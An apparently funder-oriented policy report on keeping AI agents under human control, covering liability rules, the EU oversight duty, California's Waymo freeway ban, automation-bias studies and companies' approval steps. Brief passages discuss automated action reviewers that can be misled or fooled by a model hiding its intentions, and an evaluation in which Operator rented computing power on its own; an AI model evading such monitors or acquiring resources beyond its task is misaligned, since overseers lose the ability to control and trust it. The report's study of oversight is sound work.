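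The EU has passed revised product liability rules, which are due to apply from 9 December 2026 and cover software, including AI. Victims don't have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people can rightly expect. The rules therefore fall short of strict liability as Shavell describes it, because an agent could meet this safety standard and still cause accidents for which nobody pays.

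A company can usually also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence may be important for AI systems that surprise their own developers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury or damage to personal property or data, so a business could not claim under these rules if somebody's AI agent broke into its systems.

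Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Victims still have to prove their case, and the company can still argue that it couldn't have foreseen the harm. Without this law, companies might have hoped to be less liable when their agents acted more independently.

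| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Proposed | Care to prevent hacking |
| AI LEAD Act | Proposed | Care, and less autonomy if a court accepts it as a reasonable alternative design |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn | Care |
| EU product liability rules | Apply from 9 December | Products without defects, and less autonomy only where autonomy makes a product defective |
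| California's AB 316 | In force | Nothing directly, but it removes a possible advantage of autonomy |

### How developers could avoid the cost

Developers might keep selling autonomous agents even under full strict liability, because they have several ways to avoid paying. One is to shift the cost to customers by contract. Dickinson Wright describes a major AI provider whose new commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

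Such a contract need not increase autonomy if customers understand its terms. In the worked example, a customer who would have paid $10 extra for autonomy now expects to pay $11 more for accidents, and so prefers the version with approval. But if the customer underestimates the cost of accidents by half, autonomy seems to add only $5.50 and still seems worth buying. Small firms may also be unable to pay for the harm they agree to cover.

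It makes sense for customers to bear some of the cost, since they often decide whether to turn approval off. If only developers paid, a customer could switch to full automatic approval and the developer would have to pay for any resulting harm. A better rule would increase the customer's share of the cost when the customer removes a safeguard, and the developer's share when the developer never offered one.

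Lawmakers can also restrict companies' use of contracts to limit their liability. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* has a separate title on unconscionable liability limitations, and the new EU rules bar companies from using contracts to escape liability to victims. Even without such rules, a contract between a developer and its customer doesn't bind outsiders, who can still sue the developer if the law gives them a claim.

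Insolvency is a harder problem, because a developer cannot pay more than it has. In Weil's example, the system creates a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm is $2 billion. A developer with $50 billion would expect to pay $100 million, or 5% of that, and a start-up with $50 million would expect to pay $100,000. Strict liability could therefore favour small, poorly funded developers over larger ones, unless victims can collect from another company under joint and several liability.

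Weil would require developers to buy insurance, with more cover for models that have more dangerous capabilities. A company that couldn't afford a policy or raise enough capital to cover itself couldn't deploy the system. Developers would pay premiums from the start, so the requirement would affect even those who don't worry about lawsuits that may be years away. If insurers charged less for agents that asked for approval before making payments, they would directly reward lower autonomy, but they would need accident data to set such prices.

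Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports a discussion of mandatory insurance based on the Price-Anderson Act, a US law that requires nuclear operators to carry insurance but caps what they owe after an accident. Weil rejects the cap for AI because it would leave the public to bear the risk of the worst accidents, which are the ones he most wants developers to prevent.

A developer could also publish its model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. Others could then modify the model, remove its approval steps and run it without the developer's knowledge. The panel that Keith describes thought liability would be harder to establish once several parties had modified an open model. Victims would often be unable to identify the person responsible, or would find that the person had no money to pay damages.

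Suppose the developer in the worked example earned $6 less per user by publishing the autonomous version than by selling it, and victims of the published version could recover only a quarter of the $12 harm. The developer would make $1 per user from publishing, after paying $3 in damages, but would lose $1 per user from selling the approval version under full strict liability. A rule meant to reduce autonomy would then lead the developer to release an autonomous agent that nobody could recall.

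Developers also publish weights for other reasons, such as attracting users, and it is unclear how many would do so to avoid liability. Aguirre's scheme reduces that incentive by covering the creation of a dangerous system as well as its operation. Weil thinks a developer could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of its open model to build a weapon, but not if the release merely helped rivals and so increased the pressure on everyone to hurry. He suggests that governments may need to regulate open releases directly. The new EU rules instead exempt free and open-source software that hobbyists and researchers supply outside any commercial activity.

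### What data would show an effect on design

Cessna stopped making small piston-engined planes in 1986 and blamed liability costs. It started again after Congress passed a law in 1994 that barred most lawsuits over small planes more than 18 years old. This suggests that liability can affect whether a company sells a product at all, though demand for small planes had also collapsed in the early 1980s. It is weaker evidence on whether liability leads companies to redesign products they keep selling.

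To find out whether liability rules push developers towards less autonomous AI, researchers would need regular records of how much autonomy each product allows. The records should cover which actions need approval by default, whether customers can switch approval off, and how long an agent can run without a check. The AI Agent Index already collects some of this information, so funders could pay to extend it and update it more often.

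Researchers could estimate the effect of the EU rules by comparing the EU with other places before and after the rules start. Suppose the share of agents' purchases that need approval rises from 60% to 70% in the EU over the next year, while it falls from 60% to 55% elsewhere. If the EU would otherwise have followed the same trend, the rules raised the share by 15 percentage points. But other European laws, including the AI Act's human oversight duties, could produce the same pattern. A company that sells one version worldwide might also change it everywhere, which would hide the effect.

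Because only individuals can claim under the new rules, researchers could also compare agents for consumers with agents for businesses inside the EU. If liability affects design, approval should become more common in the consumer products first. The same companies often build both kinds from the same models, so this comparison would help rule out changes in the technology as the explanation.

Insurers' price lists would show whether developers pay more to insure more autonomous AI, and internal documents from lawsuits might reveal whether lawyers' advice changed a product. Researchers would need to count approval steps separately from monitoring and security, because a developer that adds only monitoring and security has become more careful without reducing autonomy. They would also need to track what customers do with the settings, because a new approval step changes little if most customers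 soon switch it off.

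## Whether legal limits on autonomy keep decisions with people

Liability law can make companies pay for the harm that risky autonomy causes, but a company that can afford the damages can carry on as before. Governments can also limit autonomy directly by banning AI from acting alone in certain uses, requiring a person to stay in charge, or making developers show that a system is safe before it acts alone.

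Governments are trying different legal limits on AI autonomy in different fields. Diplomats are discussing bans on some autonomous weapons, the EU has passed a law requiring human oversight of high-risk AI, and California requires permits for driverless cars. These limits can keep decisions with people only if governments adopt and enforce them and the people in charge do more than approve whatever the AI suggests.

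### Talks on banning autonomous weapons

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. A person switches it on, and it attacks when its sensors detect something that fits a target description. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains, the operator may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. A drone is not autonomous in this sense if a remote pilot picks the target.

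The laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. They require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants more specific rules prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, and restricting the others.

Governments have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. Its members hold a review conference every five years, most recently in Geneva in November 2026. Before the 2026 conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether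 it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that most countries wanted binding rules on "killer robots", but the United States and Russia opposed them. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" instead. The convention works by consensus, which lets a few governments block what most others want. In October, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations.

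The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has produced bans before, including a 1995 protocol that prohibits blinding laser weapons, which armies had not yet used widely. Armies would lose more by giving up drones that choose their own targets than they did by giving up those lasers, because such drones can keep fighting after the enemy jams their radio links. Supporters of a ban could negotiate a separate treaty, as campaigners against landmines did in the 1990s, but the United States and Russia never joined the landmine treaty.

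Inspectors would also struggle to enforce a ban, because the same drone might be able to attack with or without a person's approval. Public information often doesn't reveal how much control people had over a particular attack.

### The EU's duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, which includes systems used in hiring, education, law enforcement, credit and critical infrastructure. The European Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market would fall into this category.

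The AI Act divides the duty of human oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of an AI system that assesses loan applications must make it possible for a bank's loan officer to interpret the system's recommendation, disregard it and step in if something goes wrong. The bank must choose an officer who is competent to do this. But the Act doesn't generally require a person to approve every action, so a system could probably act alone under supervision and still comply. An agent that books travel or writes ordinary software would usually fall outside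 these requirements altogether.

Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. Laux and Ruschemeier think this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt awareness will be enough, because overreliance also depends on overseers' motivation and how their employer organises the work, which providers don't control.

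Overreliance would also be hard to prove in court, because often nobody knows what the right decision was. If the loan officer wrongly accepts a recommendation to refuse a loan, the bank never finds out that the applicant would have repaid it.

These duties do not apply yet. The rules for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act that summer, after companies and member states complained that the technical standards for showing compliance weren't ready. According to the law firm Cooley, the rules for stand-alone systems now start on 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028, and providers of high-risk systems for public authorities have until August 2030.

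Even then, a provider can keep selling a system that was lawfully on the market before the deadline, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Some hiring software may therefore be exempt from the duty for years.

### California's permits for driverless cars

California allows driverless taxis to operate without a supervisor in the car, but the company needs a permit, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where its cars may drive. In November 2025 the DMV extended the permitted area of Waymo, the largest operator, to the whole San Francisco Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California. Waymo still needed another agency's approval to operate in San Diego (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, 2025).

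The DMV can also take permission away. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on a freeway in San Francisco. On 11 November the DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from every freeway in the state, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

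Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, recalled its fleet to change the software, and returned to freeways in July. The DMV will lift the order only when Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports.

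The order left Waymo free to drive on city streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week. According to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the DMV had adopted rules in April that let it impose targeted restrictions like this one. These rules make it easier to limit the service, since a regulator that could only shut it down entirely might hesitate to act over incidents in which nobody was hurt.

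### Aguirre's risk tiers

Anthony Aguirre would extend this kind of permission to AI in general. An appendix to *Keep the Future Human* sets out tiers of regulation based on autonomy, generality and intelligence, the three properties that worry him most. The more of these properties a system is "strong" in, the stricter the duties.

| System | Duties before training | Duties before release |
|---|---|---|
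| Strong in none | None | None |
| Strong in one | None | Depend on risk and use, and may include an approved safety case |
| Strong in two | Register with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Get a safety and security plan approved | A safety case guaranteeing that the risk of major harm stays below a set level, plus requirements such as a permanent off switch |
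| Above a computing limit | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A system has strong autonomy if it can perform complex, many-step tasks with little human oversight. It has strong generality if it can do a wide range of tasks, including ones its developers didn't train it for. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

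Aguirre considers OpenAI's GPT-4 strong only in generality, which would put it in the second row. A driverless taxi is strong in autonomy but not generality, and would move up a tier if it drove as well as an expert. Today's leading coding agents are probably strong in all three, so their developers would need approval before training similar systems.

As with Aguirre's safe harbour for passive AI, adding an approval screen might not move a system down a tier, because a system also counts as strongly autonomous if somebody could easily make it so. Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build a general, highly capable model that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models to be poor at planning, or building systems that answer factual questions but avoid questions about what to do.

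The only outright ban in the scheme depends on computing power. It would apply above 10²⁷ calculations for training, or 10²⁰ calculations per second in use, until an international agreement lifted the ban. Regulators can count calculations much more easily than they can measure autonomy. But better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same computing power, so Aguirre would allow an international agency to lower the limit. A model below the limit could still act alone, and regulators would have to rely on the scheme's other tiers to control it.

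### How experienced users supervise an agent

A duty of oversight assumes that people will keep supervising a system after they get used to it. The best evidence on what they do comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which found that users gave the company's coding agent, Claude Code, less freedom than it could use. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its models, and for Claude Code it could follow whole sessions and so compare new users with experienced ones.

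Claude Code asks for approval before each action unless the user changes the settings. The share of sessions with full automatic approval rose from about 20% among new users to more than 40% among those who had used it for around 750 sessions.

However, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when necessary.

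That is plausible, but the higher interruption rate doesn't prove that experienced users catch the important mistakes. Users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more guidance, and people who trusted it less may have stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions.

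Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as searching for unknown security flaws. These are upper estimates, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. People therefore seem to oversee agents less on complex tasks, where mistakes may be harder to spot.

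From this evidence, Anthropic argues that laws shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would slow users down without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit if lawmakers agreed. But its data suggest that many users would resent such a rule and, if they had to comply, might click "approve" without looking.

### How often people miss mistakes

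In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice an agent's errors by asking 36 participants to complete six small programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In two others, its code failed the automatic checks, so the problem was obvious. In the last two, it made a mistake that the checks didn't detect. The researchers had warned participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

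Participants fixed the hidden mistake in only 28 of 71 attempts (39%). In 34 of the 43 attempts where they missed it, they still rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden mistakes, compared with 17% for beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which is a reason to doubt that Anthropic's experienced users had become better at spotting errors.

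The participants improved after seeing their earlier results, fixing 28% of hidden mistakes in the first half of the study and 51% in the second. A visible failure may also have made them briefly more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and people checking code for their own employer might try harder than volunteers in a laboratory.

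In medical experiments, wrong advice has misled experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms, probably far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

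*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports another study, in which nine doctors looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI wrongly flagged a healthy scan, inexperienced doctors became much more likely to see a problem. The most experienced doctors called the same share of scans normal with or without the AI.

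Overreliance on AI isn't inevitable. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four others, all of which tested experts on tasks like those in their own jobs. Several of the nine used online workers who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answer. The EU's requirement to choose competent overseers therefore makes sense.

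But competent people can still fail to correct an AI. In a study by European Commission researchers, human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair (EU Policy Lab, 2025). Article 14 will require oversight for uses that include hiring and lending.

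Supervising agents may also make people worse at it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews decades of automation research that supports Gwern's warning about reviewers losing their skills. People who must approve a constant stream of requests also stop paying attention to what they approve. The paper recommends that employers rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and give them regular practice at the underlying work. These measures could help, though they would use up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

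Lawmakers could also require approval only for irreversible actions. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible. If that is typical, such a rule would interrupt the user about once every 125 actions, which would make it easier to read each request properly. The approval would have to come before the agent acts because, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out, overriding an irreversible action afterwards may be impossible.

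Regulators could also test whether oversight works instead of only checking that someone is assigned to it. Airports insert images of weapons into luggage scans to see whether security staff notice them. A bank could similarly insert known bad recommendations into its loan system, cancel any that its officers accepted, and report how many they caught.

### People who take the blame without having control

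If oversight often fails, a law that requires it could do harm by making the overseer responsible for mistakes that nobody could realistically have prevented. Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". The human operator of a highly automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

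Elish studied accidents in which operators had limited knowledge or control of an automated system but received most of the blame. After one crash, federal investigators blamed both poor system design and insufficient pilot training. As MIT Technology Review recounts, the public blamed only the pilots and assumed the autopilot was not at fault.

The same could happen to the loan officer who oversees an AI. Suppose the bank expects the officer to review 300 applications in an eight-hour day. The officer has the authority to overrule the AI, but 96 seconds per application is too little time to find out when it is wrong. If the AI wrongly rejects hundreds of people, the bank can still point out that a qualified person approved every decision.

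Oversight duties may not reduce autonomy, because a company can comply by hiring somebody to approve the AI's decisions. If that person also takes the blame, the company has less reason to change the system. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring enough time for each review, or by making clear that a person's approval doesn't excuse the company.

The driverless taxis that California permits have no driver to blame, so a DMV order applies to Waymo itself. Rules the DMV adopted in April also let police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations.

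### What driverless cars show

Driverless cars are the best test so far of legal limits on autonomous AI in civilian life, and the limits haven't stopped the technology from spreading. Waymo offered rides in five cities in November 2025 and in 15 metropolitan areas a year later, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

The limits have affected where and how Waymo's cars drive. Without freeways, some trips take longer or cost more, which makes human drivers more competitive. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Arizona, Texas and Florida, where California's order doesn't apply. One large state's regulator may have influenced Waymo's service across the country, although the company might have paused those rides anyway after the bad publicity.

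However, the permits keep driving decisions with people only until the company provides enough evidence, and then they allow autonomy. If companies provide that evidence, this kind of limit leads to safer agents rather than no agents.

Letting cars drive themselves may be the right result. Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over the same distance. If that also holds on freeways, sending passengers back to human drivers will cause more injuries than it prevents. Keeping people in charge makes the world safer only where people are better at the task, or where a rare AI failure could do enough harm to outweigh the AI's good average record.

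Permits also let a regulator limit total risk, which negligence law is bad at. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, even though its crash rate per mile was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The DMV can respond by restricting where the cars drive, no matter how carefully Waymo has designed them.

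General AI agents would be much harder to regulate this way. Workers see a driverless car enter a construction zone, and a video of the November police incident got more than 3.3 million views. California also publishes crash numbers. If an agent quietly sends the wrong invoices or copies private files, the victims may not find out, and nobody publishes a count. A company can also run an agent from anywhere, whereas a driverless car has to be physically in California to operate there.

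When California began requiring permits for self-driving cars, it already had an agency that licensed cars and drivers. No equivalent agency licenses general software, and one that did would have to judge thousands of different uses. Permits therefore seem more realistic for agents in fields that already have a regulator, such as medicine, banking and electricity. A medical regulator could allow an agent to renew routine prescriptions but require more evidence before letting it change a dose.

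### Who is responsible for these rules

Safety funders can take credit for a legal limit only if their work made it more likely. Most of the pressure to limit autonomous weapons has come from human rights groups, the Red Cross, the UN Secretary-General and sympathetic governments. The Future of Life Institute has also campaigned against these weapons since 2015, but it is one of many campaigners, and none of them has yet overcome opposition from the United States and Russia.

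The EU's oversight duty owes more to officials than to the AI safety community. The Commission's first draft already mentioned automation bias in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT made AI a major public issue. Laux and Ruschemeier trace the focus on providers to the EU's traditional approach to product safety. They found little in the Act's history to explain why it mentions automation bias, although the European Parliament had warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgment. Industry had a clearer effect, since its complaints helped delay the duty.

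A state agency issued California's freeway order in response to dangerous driving. Some of the political pressure for strict rules comes from people with other interests. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) quotes the head of a truckers' association who objects to relaxing safety standards for autonomous vehicles. The association's members could lose work to driverless trucks, and one developer plans to have 30,000 of them on American highways by 2030.

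Aguirre's tiers come from the safety community, which had less influence on the other limits considered here. They also have the least legal force, because no government has adopted them. The closest precedent is a 2023 US executive order that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ calculations, but the government has since rescinded it.

This record suggests that funders have had little influence on existing limits, but it doesn't rule out their having more. They may achieve more by improving rules that others have put on the agenda than by campaigning for new ones. The EU's technical standards for high-risk AI are still unfinished, and Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to the latest research on automation bias. Funders have until December 2027 to pay for experiments on which kinds of oversight work, and for experts who can argue for those kinds while the standards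 are being written.

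## Whether AI companies' own norms hold under competition

AI companies can choose to leave decisions to people even where no law requires it. A company can use its next update to make its agent ask before spending money, whereas the EU's oversight duty will have taken more than six years to get from first draft to application. But a company can drop its own rule as quickly as it introduced it, and has a reason to if rivals sell agents that ask less often.

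### What makes a company keep a rule it could drop

Employees can defend a norm by arguing for it, refusing work that breaks it or telling the public. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that they were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable while governments failed to. According to The Hill, they complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies. Six of them signed anonymously, which suggests they expected speaking out to harm them.

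Employees and journalists can quote a published policy when a company breaks it, and the policy can also acquire legal weight. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its safety practices fit California's law on powerful models and the EU's code of practice. A company that abandons such a practice may now have to explain the decision to a regulator.

Companies can also agree on a standard, so that none loses customers by following it. Reputation is less dependable, because customers and reviewers may dislike a safeguard. When OpenAI released its first agent for using websites, Futurism complained that the agent's requests for confirmation undermined the idea of having it act for the user.

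AI companies' norms include requiring some agents to ask for confirmation before consequential actions and limiting the permissions of others. For example, the version of Codex that runs on OpenAI's computers works in an isolated environment with no internet access by default. Such limits reduce the damage an agent can do, but the agent may never consult anyone while acting within them.

The third group is thresholds in companies' safety policies. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) graded the company's website agent, Operator, on four kinds of risk, including "model autonomy". OpenAI's policy allowed it to release a model only if each risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. To grade autonomy, OpenAI tested whether Operator could acquire resources and copy an AI system without help. Operator rented a powerful computer online in 60% of attempts. It failed every attempt at the two other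 main tasks, including setting up a particular language model, so OpenAI graded its autonomy risk "low".

In that policy, autonomy means the ability to escape human control. A model graded low on autonomy could still power a product that works for days without asking its user anything. Such thresholds may prevent a disaster, but they do little to keep AI a service.

### OpenAI's rule about asking first

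The confirmation rule can be traced to *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues. They recommended that agents get approval for decisions too important to get wrong, such as a large, irreversible payment. In their example, an agent told to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. They also suggested that agents stop after a set time until a person reauthorises them.

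OpenAI built the confirmation rule into Operator, which it released in January 2025. Without safeguards, the model made 13 mistakes in 100 typical tasks. Five were possibly severe or hard to undo, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder set for the wrong date. OpenAI trained Operator to ask before it completed a purchase, sent an email or deleted a calendar event. In tests it asked 92% of the times it should have, and OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. Operator also refused banking transactions, and on email sites it paused if the user left the page.

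OpenAI would probably have added confirmations to Operator even without the 2023 paper, because the agent made so many mistakes. Later in 2025, OpenAI kept the rule for Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, which asked permission before "actions of consequence".

OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, used to stop for a person's approval before acting outside its restricted workspace. In April 2026, OpenAI added a mode in which a second AI decides whether to approve these actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the mode with 10,000 actions from the company's own use. Under the old rule, Codex would have stopped for a person's approval on 720 of them. The reviewing AI approved 713 of those and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of the seven cases, and it stopped to ask a person only three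 times.

Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask users before running commands or changing files. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most paid plans have instead used an automated check by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The check blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. In late October, Anthropic began extending this default to most of its Claude apps. Users can still switch back to approving actions themselves.

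Purchases still require the user's approval. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a wallet that lets its agents pay for things. According to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, the user first reviews the seller, the items and the total, then approves the payment with a face or fingerprint scan. Most people buy things far less often than a coding agent runs commands, so these approvals interrupt them little, and the money being spent is their own.

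Anthropic argues for the change by saying that user approval had stopped working. Users approved 97% of requests. In an experiment, the company had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks and replaced one routine request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Among testers who had already seen at least 50 requests, about 5% refused.

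The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that their reviewing AI can be misled and offers no protection against a model that hides its intentions. Still, the evidence is strong enough that going back to constant approvals would be a poor goal for funders. Having users approve plans might be a better one. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them but only 3% of its requests to take single actions, so they seem to pay attention when a decision is large enough to matter.

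### Why developers at IBM limited their agents

Most agents come from product teams that never publish their own safety policy. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different teams at IBM who had worked on reducing the risks of an agent. Each developer chose one risk their team had tried to reduce and described its causes, consequences and the safeguards against it.

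Seven of the 35 developers had limited the agent's autonomy by having users confirm, approve or revise what it did. One agent, for example, asked before it ran a function that deletes policies. Fifteen had made the agent less adaptable by giving it a fixed workflow or restricting the form of its answers. Eight had limited the tools it could use or how it used them, and five had given it easier goals. These figures probably understate how common approval steps were, because each developer discussed safeguards against only one risk.

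The developers' reasons were mostly commercial. When ranking risks, 14 considered whether the agent would do its job well, 13 whether people would adopt it, and 12 how bad its failures could be in real use. Eleven considered regulation, including the EU's AI Act. Clients mattered too, and those in regulated or high-stakes fields wanted a record of everything the agent did.

Twenty-two developers said that safeguards also required extra engineering work, and 12 said that safeguards made the agent perform worse. One of them said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is".

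If developers limit agents mainly because agents make mistakes, they may lift the limits as agents improve. One developer worried less about an agent inventing functions because the team had improved its method and larger models no longer seemed to do it. Developers will probably drop approval steps that exist to catch errors once errors become rare. Limits that a client or regulator insists on should last longer, since the developer can't remove them just because the agent has improved.

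IBM is only one company, and it has an internal AI ethics board. Lee and colleagues also recruited only people who had already worked on risks, so developers elsewhere may well be less careful. Even in this group, 15 people described some risks as another team's responsibility or outside their job.

### What agent makers disclose

A norm is easier to defend if outsiders can tell when a company has broken it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, the latest edition, records what the makers of 30 leading agents had made public by the end of 2025. Its researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. Only four agents had a safety report about the agent itself and not just the model inside it. For 23 of the 30, the researchers found no information about testing by outsiders.

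Approval rules differed by type of product. Command-line coding agents asked for approval before sensitive operations such as editing files, while several browser agents asked only at risky moments such as logging in or paying. Once the user had given it a task, Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, carried on without asking. Business agents often start automatically when an email arrives or a database changes. HubSpot's agents need approval by default but can run without it when an event triggers them.

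The Index is based on documents, not tests of how the agents behaved, so some companies may have safeguards they never described. Every company had four weeks to correct its entry, but only four replied with substantive comments. The Index's information also goes out of date quickly. Less than eight months after the cutoff, Anthropic changed the approval default for Claude Code, the only agent with public information in all eight safety categories.

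### Two companies and one approval step

Suppose two companies sell similar agents, and each earns $10 million a year while both keep an approval step. A company that drops the step while its rival keeps it takes $6 million of the rival's business. Dropping it also causes accidents, which cost the company $2 million and its rival another $2 million because the public trusts all agents less.

| Yearly profit, $ million | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
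|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | A 10, B 10 | A 2, B 14 |
| A drops approval | A 14, B 2 | A 6, B 6 |

Whatever B does, A earns $4 million more by dropping the step. B is in the same position, so both drop it, and each earns $6 million instead of $10 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Firms face the same problem when they would all be better off with tools but each buys an agent.

The company drops the step if the business it wins or keeps by doing so is worth more than the resulting accidents cost it.

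Customers who value control make *s* smaller. If a company won only $1 million of business by dropping the step, it would lose $1 million overall, so both companies would keep the step without any agreement. Purchases may be roughly like this, since many people want to see the price before they pay. Funders could encourage this by helping large buyers, such as hospitals and government departments, write approval steps into their contracts.

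A binding rule adds a penalty to *x*. In the example, a fine of more than $4 million would be enough if regulators caught every violation, but it would have to exceed $8 million if they caught only half.

Verification alone would not help if the companies made this choice only once, because A would drop the step even if it were certain that B had kept it. It can help if they choose again every year and each keeps the step only as long as the other does. Until its rival notices and follows, the first company to drop the step earns $4 million a year more than if both had kept it. Afterwards it earns $4 million a year less. If the rival notices after one year, keeping the step is the better choice for any company that values next year's profit more than half as much as this year's. If the rival takes three years to notice, the company must value each year's profit at more than 79% of the previous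 year's.

Many established firms are that patient, so the calculation gives some hope for voluntary norms. There is less hope if an early lead lasts. If the customers who switched in the first year never came back, the first company to drop the step would earn $12 million a year even after its rival followed, and no threat of retaliation would deter it. A third company could also refuse to take part.

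Anyone who buys an agent can see whether it asks for approval, so rivals can easily check each other's products. They would find it much harder to check how a company uses agents internally.

The history of coding agents only partly fits the game. OpenAI and Anthropic both moved away from human approval within a few months, as the game predicts. But if Anthropic's figures are right, automated checks prevent more accidents than tired users do, and each company would gain from the change even without rivals. Anthropic also reports that business customers who use the automated check complete about 25% more pieces of work. Competition may have sped up the change, but it probably wasn't the only cause.

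### Promises to slow down in 2026

Several events in 2026 tested whether AI companies would hold back when their leaders said they wanted to. The events mostly concerned the pace of AI development rather than whether products are agents. A company could halve the speed of its research and still sell agents that never ask permission. But companies face the same dilemma over pace as over agents, and the events show how much employees can do about it.

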